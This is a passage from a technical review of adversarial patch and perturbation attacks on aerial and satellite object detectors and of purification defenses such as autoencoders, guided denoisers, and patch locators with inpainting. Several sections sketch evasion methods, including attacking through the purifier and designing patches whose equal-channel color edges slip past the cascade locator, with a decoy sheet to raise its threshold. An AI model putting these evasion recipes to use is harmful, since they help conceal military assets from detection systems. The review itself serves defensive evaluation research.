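- A single large gradient step does more damage than many small ones. An iterative attack should be the stronger of the two, so it has probably become stuck.
- Attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with full access. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80 percent accuracy against its designers' gradient attack but only 67 percent against images transferred from another model.
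- An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some images. An attacker with no limit can paint a whole car park gray, and no detector can find cars in that.
- Random sampling within the limit finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

One defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined had nearly 40 percent accuracy even when an attack could change every pixel by half the full range, which is enough to turn any image uniformly gray. Its designers took the decline in accuracy as larger changes were allowed as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code computed logarithms in a numerically unstable way. After they removed the unstable steps and improved the attack, accuracy at a realistic limit on pixel changes fell from the reported 57 percent to below 5 percent.

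When masking is likely, the attacker can measure how the output changes over a wider interval instead of using derivatives. In the rounding example, the attacker subtracts the score 16 levels below the current value from the score 16 levels above it, then divides by 32. At $x = 110$ this gives (0.26 − 0.90)/32 = −0.02, which is the slope that the squeezer masked, and the result is the same at $x = 100$. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar method on a classifier deliberately designed with many jumps, averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of each image. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell to 0.16 percent, compared with a claimed 50.0 percent.

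The absence of these signs does not prove that a purifier is sound, and Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case. Many papers also report too few results to check for the signs. A reader needs accuracy at several attack strengths, a comparison of one-step and iterative attacks, and results for at least one attack that uses no gradients. A paper that reports only one attack at one strength shows none of the signs, even if its defense masks gradients.

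### What carries over to aerial detectors

All the adaptive results above come from image classifiers, and many of them from images 28 or 32 pixels wide. The derivations also apply to object detectors, since the chain rule, BPDA and EOT do not depend on what $f$ returns. The attacker only has to replace the classification loss with one that lowers the confidence of every box on the target. The measured values may not transfer, however. Rounding multiplied the change an attack needs by four on CIFAR-10, but it cannot be assumed to do the same on a satellite tile.

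These filters should do little against the printed patches that threaten aerial detectors, even when the attack is not adaptive. Rounding to four bits leaves 16 levels per channel, 17 gray levels apart, so it moves a pixel value by at most 8.5. That can erase a faint perturbation, but a patch may use the full range from black to white. A median filter three pixels wide removes isolated specks, but a decal on a car roof can be dozens of pixels across. JPEG discards the finest detail in each block, most of which the camera has already averaged away.

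The smoothness penalty usually used in patch design is meant to help the pattern survive printing and low resolution, but it also moves the pattern into the frequencies that JPEG keeps. Wang and colleagues also describe physical patches as smooth enough by design to survive compression. Feature squeezing and JPEG compression are better suited to countering faint perturbations over the whole image, but an attacker who can add those to the recorded pixels has the digital control that BPDA and EOT require.

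## Autoencoders and learned filters for drone and satellite images

Unlike JPEG compression or a median filter, a learned denoiser can learn from its training images what a car roof usually looks like from above, and replace an adversarial patch on a car with a plausible image of the roof. The denoiser is usually an autoencoder, whose encoder condenses the image into a coarse summary and whose decoder builds a full-size image from that summary. A U-Net is an autoencoder with extra connections from each encoder level to the decoder level of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the summary.

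### Restoring vehicles under patches

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, built a purifier for drones. They treat a patch as hiding part of a vehicle and train a U-Net to restore that part. The U-Net has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with 7 to 21 million for the detectors it protects. Its encoder drops the coarsest level and adds a finer one because vehicles look small from a drone.

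The network never sees an adversarial patch in training. Pathak and colleagues noticed that such patches resemble textures, so they used pictures from the Describable Textures Dataset, a public collection, as substitutes. For each vehicle in a training image $x$, they rotate, recolor and rescale a texture and paste it inside the vehicle's labeled box, which gives the patched image $x'$. Training then reduces the squared error between the purifier's output and the original image, pixel by pixel:

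$$L = \sum_{i,j} \big(x_{ij} - g(x')_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Most pixels in the loss sum lie outside any patch, so the network also learns to copy its input there. Inside a patch, it has to infer the vehicle from the surrounding pixels. The loss doesn't include a detector, so an operator can put the same purifier in front of any detector.

To test it, they trained seven detectors (versions of SSD, RetinaNet, EfficientDet and YOLOv5) to find cars, vans, buses and trucks in VisDrone, a public set of drone images taken at many heights and angles. They optimized patches to lower the detectors' classification scores, with the usual penalties for unprintable colors and abrupt color changes. During evaluation, each patch covered 20 percent of the area of a vehicle's box.

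Pathak and colleagues had first removed every object smaller than 0.1 percent of the image. At the input size of 640 by 640 pixels, that limit is about 410 pixels, or a square 20 pixels wide, and a patch on the smallest remaining vehicle is about 9 pixels wide. About 90 percent of the images remained, but they do not report what share of the vehicles did. The results therefore do not cover the smallest vehicles, where a purifier has the fewest visible pixels to work from.

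The table gives means over the seven detectors. The AP column averages the published values for each detector, and the purified figures for gray and random patches are calculated from the reported relative reductions of about 13 and 21 percent. ASR here is averaged over recall levels and the four classes, so it cannot be compared with a rate at one fixed confidence threshold.

| Patch on each vehicle | AP, no purifier | ASR, no purifier | ASR, with autoencoder |
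|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | – | – |
| Plain gray | 0.28 | 53% | about 46% |
| Random noise | 0.27 | 55% | about 44% |
| Adversarial | 0.13 | 84% | 59% |

A plain gray patch with no adversarial pattern makes the detectors miss about half of the vehicles they would otherwise find. Roughly 53 points of the 84 percent ASR therefore come from covering part of the vehicle, and 31 from the adversarial pattern. The autoencoder lowers the ASR by 25 points to 59 percent, close to that of a gray patch with no defense. It removes most of the adversarial pattern's effect but leaves most of the effect of occlusion, although it was meant to restore the hidden pixels.

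Some of the adversarial pattern also gets through the purifier. When both patches are purified, the adversarial one still hides about 13 points more than the gray one. Pathak and colleagues describe a translucent effect where the patch used to be, which suggests that the output mixes restored vehicle with leftover patch.

The training loss probably explains why the occlusion remains. Expected squared error is lowest when the network outputs the conditional mean, the average of all the clean images that fit the input. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be white (1) or black (0). Predicting either color gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while predicting gray (0.5) gives 0.25, so the network learns to output gray. The visible part of a car's roof usually shows the color of the rest, but the position of a window or the load on a truck remains uncertain and comes out blurred. The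 detector then receives a vehicle with a featureless area in the middle, much like a vehicle under a gray patch. A larger network trained with the same loss would have the same tendency. Pathak and colleagues suggest more advanced inpainting as the next step. They also trained the same U-Net to find the patch and black it out, but this protected the detectors less than restoration did.

The purifier added only about 4 percent to the average processing time per image, before any optimization for a drone's hardware.

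For their small physical test, Pathak and colleagues photographed 1:50 scale toy vehicles from 1 to 6 feet above, equivalent to 15 to 91 m for real vehicles, and fine-tuned a YOLOv5 detector on about a hundred of these pictures. They show an image in which a printed patch hides a toy car from the detector and the purifier makes it detectable again. They give no success rate, so the test shows that the method can work on a printed patch but not how often it does.

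Pathak and colleagues optimized every patch in the study against the detector alone, without the autoencoder. They call the setting white-box because the attacker has a copy of the detector and its training data. An attacker could easily include the autoencoder in the optimization, because a U-Net is differentiable throughout and BPDA would be unnecessary. The attacker could then search for patterns that the U-Net does not detect as a patch, or that it turns into something equally harmful. Pathak and colleagues concede that patterns unlike the training textures are likely to escape the defense. An attacker who knows about the purifier can still use the existing patches, and so can expect at least the 59 percent.

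The paper also reports no AP for unpatched images with the autoencoder switched on, since the clean AP of 0.59 is for the detectors alone. A drone will rarely fly over an adversarial patch, so even a small loss of AP on ordinary images could outweigh the benefit. Such a loss is plausible because training with squared error can also blur the fine detail of small vehicles.

### Filtering adversarial clouds

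Sun, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, trained a filter called DefenseNet against a fainter attack that covers the whole image. In salient object detection, the network returns a map marking the pixels that belong to the most prominent objects, such as a ship or an airport, instead of drawing boxes. The main score is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall over pixels and equals 1 for a perfect map.

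The attack hides in a synthetic cloud. Given a clear image $I$, a cloud mask $M$ and an exposure matrix $E$ that brightens or darkens each pixel, the cloudy image is

$$\hat I = I \odot E \odot (1 - M) + M.$$

The attacker begins with $E = 1$ everywhere and a random cloud for $M$, then adjusts both in ten gradient steps to raise the saliency network's error. $M$ may move by at most 0.03 and $E$ by at most 0.06. For a pixel with brightness 0.4 under cloud of thickness 0.5, the ordinary cloudy value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.70. Raising $M$ and $E$ to their limits gives 0.4 × 1.06 × 0.47 + 0.53 = 0.729, a change of about 7 gray levels out of 255. Another network, which learns to tell ordinary clouds from attacked ones, adds a penalty that keeps the result looking natural. Although the clouds look realistic, the attack is digital. Sun and colleagues imagine someone altering the image between acquisition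 and processing, for example during transmission.

DefenseNet trains on attacked images $\hat I$ and on copies $\hat I_g$ with extra random noise in the cloud and the exposure. The noisy copies are meant to prepare it for attacks it has not seen. With $I$ again as the clear image, the loss is

$$L = \lVert g(\hat I) - I \rVert_1 + \lVert g(\hat I_g) - I \rVert_1 + 0.1\,\lVert g(\hat I) - g(\hat I_g) \rVert_1.$$

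The target is the cloud-free image, so the purifier has to remove the cloud as well as the attack. Sun and colleagues also trained a version built on FFA-Net, an existing haze-removal network. The table gives F-measures for DAFNet, the saliency network they attacked. The last two rows show standard attacks that change pixel values in an ordinary cloudy image by up to 8 gray levels: projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps, and VMIFGSM, a momentum method designed to transfer between networks.

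| Image | No purifier | JPEG | DefenseNet | DefenseNet with FFA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.905 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary cloud | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Cloud with projected gradient descent | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.724 | 0.778 |
| Cloud with VMIFGSM | 0.133 | 0.271 | 0.327 | 0.534 |

Against the attack it trained on, DefenseNet brings the score almost back to that of an ordinary cloudy image. It is much less dependable against attacks it had not seen, and VMIFGSM still lowers the score to 0.327. The noisy copies raised DefenseNet's mean F-measure over six attacks from 0.43 to 0.57.

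Sun and colleagues state that DefenseNet defends against adversarial clouds "in white-box setting" and against other attacks in a black-box setting. They call an attack white-box if it uses DAFNet's gradients and is of the type that DefenseNet saw in training. The attacks they call black-box are of types it had not seen, though on DAFNet these also use that network's gradients. None of the attacks differentiates through DefenseNet, so in the terms used for detectors, they are all detector-only attacks. Training alternates between an attack step and a defense step, but the attack step also computes its gradients on DAFNet alone, so the attacker never responds to what the purifier learns.

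In the table, purified images with adversarial clouds score 0.823 and those with ordinary clouds only 0.775, so DAFNet oddly does better on the attacked images than on the harmless ones. This may be partly because DefenseNet trained only on attacked inputs and treats every cloud as an attacked one. Another possible cause is that an attack computed from the correct answer leaves traces of that answer in the image, an effect that *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) calls label leaking. The cloud attack raises the error relative to a human-drawn map of the objects, so the perturbation may reveal their outlines, and a network that trains on thousands of such images could learn to use them. Recomputing the attack from DAFNet's own prediction instead of the human map would test the second explanation.

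The purifiers' effect on unattacked images is only partly known. DefenseNet lowers the F-measure on ordinary cloudy images by 0.05, while the FFA-Net version raises it slightly. Sun and colleagues report no results for clear images passed through either purifier, so the paper doesn't show how a filter trained to remove clouds affects cloudless images. They also tested three other saliency networks, but several of those results are identical to the last digit for different attacks or networks, probably because of copying errors. The DAFNet results are therefore safer to rely on.

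### Small pixel errors and the guided denoiser

Both purifiers learn by reducing the difference between pixels. Liao and colleagues showed for ImageNet classifiers that, when the perturbation is faint, this difference is a poor predictor of whether the network behind the purifier will work. They trained denoisers on 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 clean ones and measured the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier. The table gives this accuracy in percent under attacks that were computed without the denoiser and may change each pixel by up to 4 or 16 gray levels.

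| Denoiser | Clean | Attacked, 4 levels | Attacked, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Plain autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| U-Net, loss on class scores | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |

The plain autoencoder lost so much detail that clean accuracy fell by 18 points. The U-Net with a pixel loss kept the detail and, at the limit of 16 levels, cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier still did slightly worse than with no denoiser. Liao and colleagues found that the leftover perturbation grew from layer to layer of the classifier until, near the output, it was almost as large as the original attack, an effect they call error amplification.

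Their remedy was to compare what the classifier makes of the two images, instead of the images themselves. If $f_l(x)$ is the classifier's internal response at layer $l$, the denoiser trains to reduce

$$L = \lVert f_l(g(x')) - f_l(x) \rVert_1.$$

The best-balanced version of the high-level guided denoiser used the raw class scores just before the final probabilities. Its output contains more pixel noise than the attacked image, because it adds its own perturbation to push the classifier back towards the right answer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that purifiers rarely restore the original input and more often smooth the perturbation into a consistent, weaker response.

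One network guides the denoiser's training, but an operator can then use the denoiser with a different network. A ResNet classifier reached 71.7 percent accuracy at 16 levels with a denoiser guided by Inception v3, and 72.9 percent with one guided by the ResNet itself. A defense using a version of this method placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on adversarial defenses.

In a footnote, Liao and colleagues concede that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks", meaning that the attacker does not know about the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran a standard gradient attack through the denoiser and classifier together. They did not have to modify the attack, because the denoiser is differentiable and contains no randomness. With changes of at most 4 gray levels per pixel, their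 attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent, compared with 75.2 percent under the oblivious attack, and produced the attackers' chosen wrong label every time. They add that the oblivious attacker was meant only as an extremely weak opponent, useful for showing that some defenses fail even then.

DefenseNet is probably just as exposed, because it is a trained network in front of another network and faces the same kind of faint perturbation. It is less certain that the autoencoder of Pathak and colleagues is as exposed, because a patch attacker controls only a fifth of each vehicle's box and the pattern has to survive printing and changes of viewpoint. Those limits make the attack harder, but they come from the physical setting, not from the autoencoder.

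A guided denoiser also exists for overhead images, though only for scene classification, which gives a whole image one label such as beach or farmland. Xu, Yu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, trained it with three losses, which measure differences in pixels, in a classifier's internal features, and in its final probabilities. They tested it on attacked images from an existing public collection. On one of the collection's two sets, it raised VGG16's accuracy from 19.5 to 68.7 percent but ResNet18's only from 3.0 to 9.9 percent, even though ResNet18 had guided its training. Without a defense, ResNet18 had by far the lowest accuracy of the sixteen classifiers, which suggests that the attacks had been computed against it or a very similar model. If so, the denoiser mainly removed attacks already weakened by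 transfer to other classifiers. Xu, Yu and Ghamisi report no adaptive attack and no accuracy on clean images.

### Purifying by gradient descent

Could a designer keep the learned denoiser but deny the attacker its gradient? Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, claim to have done this for image classifiers. Their method, APuDAE, trains an autoencoder $D$ to remove random noise but does not use its output as the purified image. It measures the reconstruction error $R(x) = \lVert x - D(x) \rVert^2$, which tends to be higher for attacked images than for clean ones, and changes the image in small steps to reduce it:

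$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,\nabla R(x_k).$$

This preserves more detail than a pass through the autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 95.4 percent without a purifier, 79.0 percent with the plain autoencoder and 90.8 percent with a version of APuDAE that adds noise at each step. Under an iterative attack that targeted only the classifier, accuracy was 36.7 percent with the plain autoencoder and 72.9 percent with APuDAE.

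Kalaria and colleagues also argue that the purification is non-differentiable, so an attacker cannot attack it directly. The mathematics does not support this. Each step of the basic method is a formula in $x_k$, and its derivative is $I - \alpha \nabla^2 R(x_k)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 R$ is the matrix of second derivatives. By the chain rule, $n$ steps have the derivative

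$$J_g(x) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 R(x_{n-1})\big)\cdots\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 R(x_0)\big).$$

For common networks this derivative exists almost everywhere. It may take a lot of computation, and it may vanish or explode over many steps, but an attacker can then use BPDA. Suppose that in one direction each step shrinks a deviation by 5 percent. After 15 steps the true derivative is $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$, while BPDA with the identity assumes 1. The sign is still right, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would take the same step. With many pixels, different directions shrink by different amounts, so the approximation also distorts the gradient's direction somewhat. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, BPDA with the identity works well on purifiers whose output stays close to their input, such as blurring and JPEG, and much less well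 on diffusion models, which redraw more of the image. APuDAE changes the image in small steps, so it should be one of the easier targets.

Kalaria and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. The first replaces the whole purification with a single pass through the autoencoder, and it left the best version of APuDAE with 68.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second also tries to keep the reconstruction error low, so that the purifier has little to correct, and it left 50.7 percent. On ImageNet the second attack left 40.7 percent, even though the test used only images the classifier had originally got right and counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top ten. The first attack is also hard to interpret, because the printed formula differentiates only the classifier. The code probably did include the autoencoder, since accuracy with the plain autoencoder as the defense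 fell to 19.9 percent. But neither the formula nor the single autoencoder pass matches BPDA, which would run the real purification forward at every step.

The closest independent test comes from Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They attacked nine classifier defenses that, like APuDAE, run an optimization on each input. APuDAE itself was not among them, but two came close to it:

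- One defense reduces reconstruction error inside the classifier, by correcting the responses of its layers. Its designers had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because the gradients were too difficult to compute. In a reproduction by Croce and colleagues, it kept 34.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack on the classifier alone. BPDA lowered this to 9.5 percent, and a better search with the same gradients lowered it to 5.6 percent, with changes of at most 2 gray levels.
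- Another purifies the image by gradient steps until the classifier gives similar answers for two altered copies of it. Its designers had reported 51.0 percent accuracy. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradient over the intermediate images as well as the final one, so that the attack misled the whole path of the purification, and accuracy fell to 3.7 percent. The defense also took 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone.

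These results refute the argument that an optimization inside the purifier stops attacks, but they don't prove that every such purifier fails. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) describes a purifier that searches near the input for an image with low average reconstruction error under added noise. Hoang and colleagues tested it with BPDA themselves, after fixing the purifier's random numbers, giving them to the attacker, and training the classifier on purified images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 gray levels, accuracy was 87.9 percent under an attack on the classifier alone and 48.2 percent under BPDA. Letting the purifier move the image 1.5 times as far raised accuracy under BPDA to 69.1 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 91.2 to 85.7 percent. Hoang and colleagues approximated the purifier's derivative only with the identity, without the intermediate gradients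 that had worked for Croce and colleagues, so a better attack may well lower the 69.1 percent.

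## Locating, erasing and inpainting patches in aerial images

A purifier that first locates the patch can replace it completely, without the translucent traces that Pathak and colleagues saw in their autoencoder's output, and leave the rest of the image untouched. But any patch the locator misses reaches the detector unchanged. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection*, built such a purifier for satellite images of tanks and present it as the first defense for object detection in optical remote sensing. Their purifier is based on two defenses for image classifiers that other researchers had already broken.

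### Earlier patch locators and how they failed

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start from the observation that pixel values change abruptly inside an adversarial patch. At each pixel they measure the size of the change along the horizontal direction $a$ and the vertical direction $b$:

$$\lVert\nabla x\rVert = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}.$$

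This is a gradient across the image, not the gradient of a loss. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives an edge map $e(x)$. Local gradients smoothing sets the map to zero in every block of 15 by 15 pixels whose average is 0.1 or less, then darkens the image wherever the map is still positive:

$$\hat x = x \odot \big(1 - \lambda\, e(x)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 2.3$, any pixel with a map value above 0.43 turns black. On clean ImageNet photographs, the defense lowered a classifier's accuracy from 75.6 to 71.1 percent. A patch covering 2 percent of the image cut accuracy to 11.0 percent, and the defense raised it to 70.9 percent.

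Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, looks for the patch in a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's decision. The defense blacks out the patch, which appears in the map as a dense cluster. The literature calls this defense digital watermarking because it resembles removing a watermark. The map also highlights the real object in a clean image, so the defense misclassified 12 percent of clean images in Hayes's test. On a different classifier, Naseer and colleagues measured a drop in clean accuracy from 75.6 to 52.8 percent. Hayes also found that the defense repaired 98 percent of attacked images when the attacker changed 2 percent of the image's pixels, all in one compact region, but only 4.6 percent when the attacker could scatter the same number over the whole image.

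In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) then attacked both defenses with compact patches placed only in the corners of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Defense and patch size | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing, 42 by 42 pixels | 78 | 14 |
| Local gradients smoothing, 60 by 60 pixels | 71 | 3 |
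| Digital watermarking, 42 by 42 pixels | 56 | 13 |
| Digital watermarking, 60 by 60 pixels | 45 | 5 |

BPDA with the identity was enough against digital watermarking. Naseer and colleagues had tried the same attack on local gradients smoothing, and it succeeded on only 18 percent of images, compared with 88 percent for an undefended classifier. Chiang and colleagues instead differentiated through the smoothing formula. This derivative includes a term that the identity omits, which reflects that more contrast around a pixel raises $e(x)$ and so darkens the pixel. An attacker who computes this term therefore learns to make the patch smoother. For example, the defense reduces a pixel of brightness 0.8 with a map value of 0.3 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.25. If the attacker softens the surroundings until the map value is 0.05, the pixel keeps a brightness of 0.71.

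### The cascade, step by step

Xue and colleagues compute the edge map separately for the red, green and blue channels. They observed that an edge in a natural scene usually looks much the same in all three, while the borders between a patch's colors do not. Their next step, mutual elimination, subtracts the channels from one another to cancel the natural edges:

$$c = |e_R - e_G| + |e_B - e_G| + |e_B - e_R|.$$

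This sum always equals twice the gap between the largest and smallest of the three values, so it lies between 0 and 2. Some idealized edges show what it responds to:

| Edge between | $e_R, e_G, e_B$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| White and black | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Red and black | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Red and green | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Red and cyan | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Red and cyan cancel because the edge map records how much each channel changes but not whether it rises or falls.

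To make the patch stand out further, Xue and colleagues add an offset $\beta$ to $c$, raise the result to a power $\alpha$, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 over the image:

$$s = \frac{(c+\beta)^\alpha - \min (c+\beta)^\alpha}{\max (c+\beta)^\alpha - \min (c+\beta)^\alpha}.$$

The locator uses $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$ and keeps pixels with $s$ above 0.25. If $c$ ranges from 0 to 2 in an image, a background pixel with $c = 0.5$ has $s = (1.5^3 - 1)/(3^3 - 1) \approx 0.09$, so the locator discards it. The cutoff in this image is about $c = 0.96$. The locator then merges neighboring pixels into regions, discards regions smaller than 20 pixels, and draws a rectangle around each remaining region.

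Erasing these rectangles is not enough, because a patch often lies on the tank and erasing it removes part of the tank too. Xue and colleagues show an example in which YOLOv3's detections drop sharply after erasure. A traditional inpainting method, which extends colors inward from the rim of the hole, loses nearly all the texture, so Xue and colleagues use an existing two-stage inpainting network. The first stage produces a rough fill, and the second refines it using features from similar parts of the surroundings. The refining stage trains against a critic network that learns to distinguish filled images from real ones. They trained the inpainter on ImageNet rather than overhead images, and gave it a crop five times the width and height of the hole.

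The last part of the cascade trains the detector with random erasing, which has a 50 percent chance of covering 2 to 20 percent of a tank's box with a white rectangle. This teaches the detector to recognize partly hidden tanks. An operator who cannot retrain the detector can use the locator and the inpainter alone.

### Results on satellite images of tanks

The data set contains 1,000 Google Earth images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each with 1 to 20 tanks. Xue and colleagues held back 100 images for testing. They optimized a strong patch and a less conspicuous one against YOLOv3, and a strong patch against YOLOv4. Each patch's width was about 20 percent of the tank's longer side.

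The table gives AP in percent for the strong patches. In the paper, "AP60" means AP at an objectness threshold of 0.60, not a box-overlap threshold.

| Threshold | YOLOv3, clean, no defense | YOLOv3, patched, cascade | YOLOv4, clean, no defense | YOLOv4, patched, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.40 | 91.47 | 98.09 | 97.27 |
| 0.20 | 87.03 | 86.08 | 98.09 | 96.68 |
| 0.60 | 68.59 | 66.48 | 97.59 | 95.42 |
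| 0.90 | 32.67 | 26.39 | 95.91 | 92.51 |

Without the cascade, the patches reduced AP to 0.11 percent or less. With it, AP60 was 2.11 points below the clean figure for YOLOv3 and 2.17 points below for YOLOv4. At a threshold of 0.90, YOLOv3 lost 6.28 points, almost a fifth of its clean AP, so the detector finds the repaired tanks but with lower confidence. The YOLOv4 results use a looser criterion for position, counting a box as correct at an overlap of 0.2 IoU, compared with 0.5 for YOLOv3.

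The result was less favorable with the patch beside the tank, where YOLOv3's AP60 with the cascade was 57.36 percent, 11 points below the clean figure. A patch beside the tank hides none of it, so a perfect locator and a clean fill should restore nearly the full score. The shortfall counts against the conclusion of Xue and colleagues, who call the two placements almost equal and infer that the locator is accurate. They attribute the remaining loss to the detector's pooling layers, which blend neighboring features, but patches that the locator missed or only partly covered would also lower the score.

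It is hard to say how much of the recovery comes from the purifier, because Xue and colleagues do not report how well the retrained detector performs on patched images with the purifier off. If they computed the patches against the original detector, some of the resistance may come from the change of detector. In their ablation, AP and recall were much lower without random erasing, and an erasing probability of 50 percent worked better than 20 or 90 percent. Nearly square rectangles worked best, probably because the patches were square, and they note that patches of other shapes would need different training settings.

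They also varied the patch's width from 10 to 40 percent of the tank's longer side. Larger patches caused larger losses. They are easier to locate but leave the inpainter less of the tank to work from.

Xue and colleagues state that a defense must not degrade performance on clean images, but they report clean results only for the detector without the cascade. The cascade is likely to degrade that performance, because the locator's threshold is relative to the strongest colored edge in each image. If that edge has $c = 0.4$ in an unattacked image, rescaling raises it to 1 and every pixel above about 0.13 passes the threshold. The size limit of 20 pixels filters out little, because with the published settings the merging step expands even a single pixel into a 5 by 5 block, which has 25. The purifier would then cut and refill at least one hole in almost every clean image. This may do little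 harm in open terrain, but a town with red roofs and painted vehicles has many colored edges.

### Whether a patch seen from above must be conspicuous

Chiang and colleagues defeated the earlier defenses, but Xue and colleagues argue that the same approach would fail on aerial images. A target fills few pixels in an overhead image, and weather and haze weaken the signal further. Fine noise would be lost before it reached the sensor, so a working patch needs areas of strong color. The borders between those areas differ from channel to channel in a way that is rare in natural scenes. They conclude that smoothing the patch to hide it from the locator would also make it harmless to the detector.

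Some evidence suggests that effective patches tend to be colorful. Adhikari and colleagues added a penalty for colorfulness when they optimized a small patch for aircraft, and the duller patch lowered AP much less than the unrestricted one. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) built 24 patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans, and found the patches on average 24 percent more detectable than the vehicles. These results cover only the patches that two groups made, so they don't rule out an effective patch that is hard to find.

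Xue and colleagues' own experiment provides little support for the claim that smoothing makes a patch ineffective. They applied a Gaussian blur of increasing radius to the less conspicuous patch. The table gives YOLOv3's AP60, which was 68.59 percent on clean images.

| Blur radius in pixels | No defense | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.60 | 59.27 |
| 2 | 11.69 | 66.71 |
| 4 | 13.29 | 65.00 |
| 8 | 17.09 | 63.12 |

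Even the most blurred patch reduced the AP by three quarters. The cascade still recovered most of that loss, so the locator can evidently find patches with soft edges. But Xue and colleagues blurred patches that they had optimized against the detector alone. An attacker who included the blur in the optimization could search for a pattern that works well when smooth, like the car-roof patches of Wang and colleagues.

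Other researchers have optimized patches directly for a natural appearance. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rust-Style Patch*, used style transfer, which redraws an image in the texture of another, to make patches that look like rust. On NWPU VHR-10, a public set of overhead images, these patches succeeded in 78.2 percent of cases. The attacked images had a structural similarity of 0.926 to the originals, where 1 means identical. In physical tests with everyday objects instead of overhead views, the patches succeeded in 70.6 percent of cases indoors and 65.3 percent outdoors. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, claim to hide large military assets with patches optimized to limit visible color difference.

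These attacks suggest that an overhead patch need not look conspicuous to a person. Nobody has tested whether the locator would miss them. Rust on gray metal is a colored edge, though a muted one. The rust patches also worked much better when they were larger. On everyday objects, the success rate was 95.7 percent at a patch size ratio of 13.5 percent but only 7.7 percent at 6 percent. A square patch 20 percent as wide as a tank's longer side covers about 4 percent of a square box around the tank. A naturalistic patch may therefore need more area, which would also make it harder to inpaint.

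An attacker who knows the locator's formula does not need a dull patch at all. In the idealized table, red and cyan cancel, and so do any two colors whose red, green and blue values differ by equal amounts. The attacker could fix a base color $p_0$ and optimize only a single brightness pattern $t(a,b)$:

$$p(a,b) = p_0 + t(a,b)\,(1,-1,-1).$$

Every edge inside this patch has equal strength in all three channels, so $c$ is zero however strong the colors are. Printing, lighting and the camera would make the strengths somewhat unequal, but $c$ only has to stay below the threshold. The attacker could also raise that threshold by laying a red-and-black sheet on the ground nearby. The locator would find the sheet, but its high value of $c$ would make weaker edges elsewhere in the image less likely to exceed the threshold.

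A pattern restricted in this way might not hide a tank, and nobody has tested whether it can. But the restriction is much weaker than the one Xue and colleagues rely on, because the attacker can still use strong color and high contrast. They did not optimize any patch to evade the locator, so their results measure resistance to attacks on the detector alone.

### Learning to locate and inpaint together

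A learned locator does not depend on one fixed formula. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, trained one for ground-level photographs of traffic signs, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later published a version of the method under the same title. One branch of the locator detects the patch's outline, and the other detects the unusually large internal responses that a patch produces in a deep network. The inpainter first matches the mean and spread of the damaged area to those of a narrow ring around it, then reconstructs the content. Its loss compares both pixels and the internal responses of a separate classifier, much like the loss of the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues.

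Chen and Wei first tried to train the locator and inpainter through one shared encoder, but the locator pushed the encoder towards a two-valued map, while the inpainter needed detail. They instead trained the two in alternating stages, with the inpainter learning from the locator's predicted masks. When they filled the located region with black instead of inpainting it, accuracy on attacked signs fell from 92.9 to 73.9 percent. This supports Xue and colleagues' view that erasing alone is not enough. The defense lowered classifiers' accuracy on clean images by only 0 to 1.9 points.

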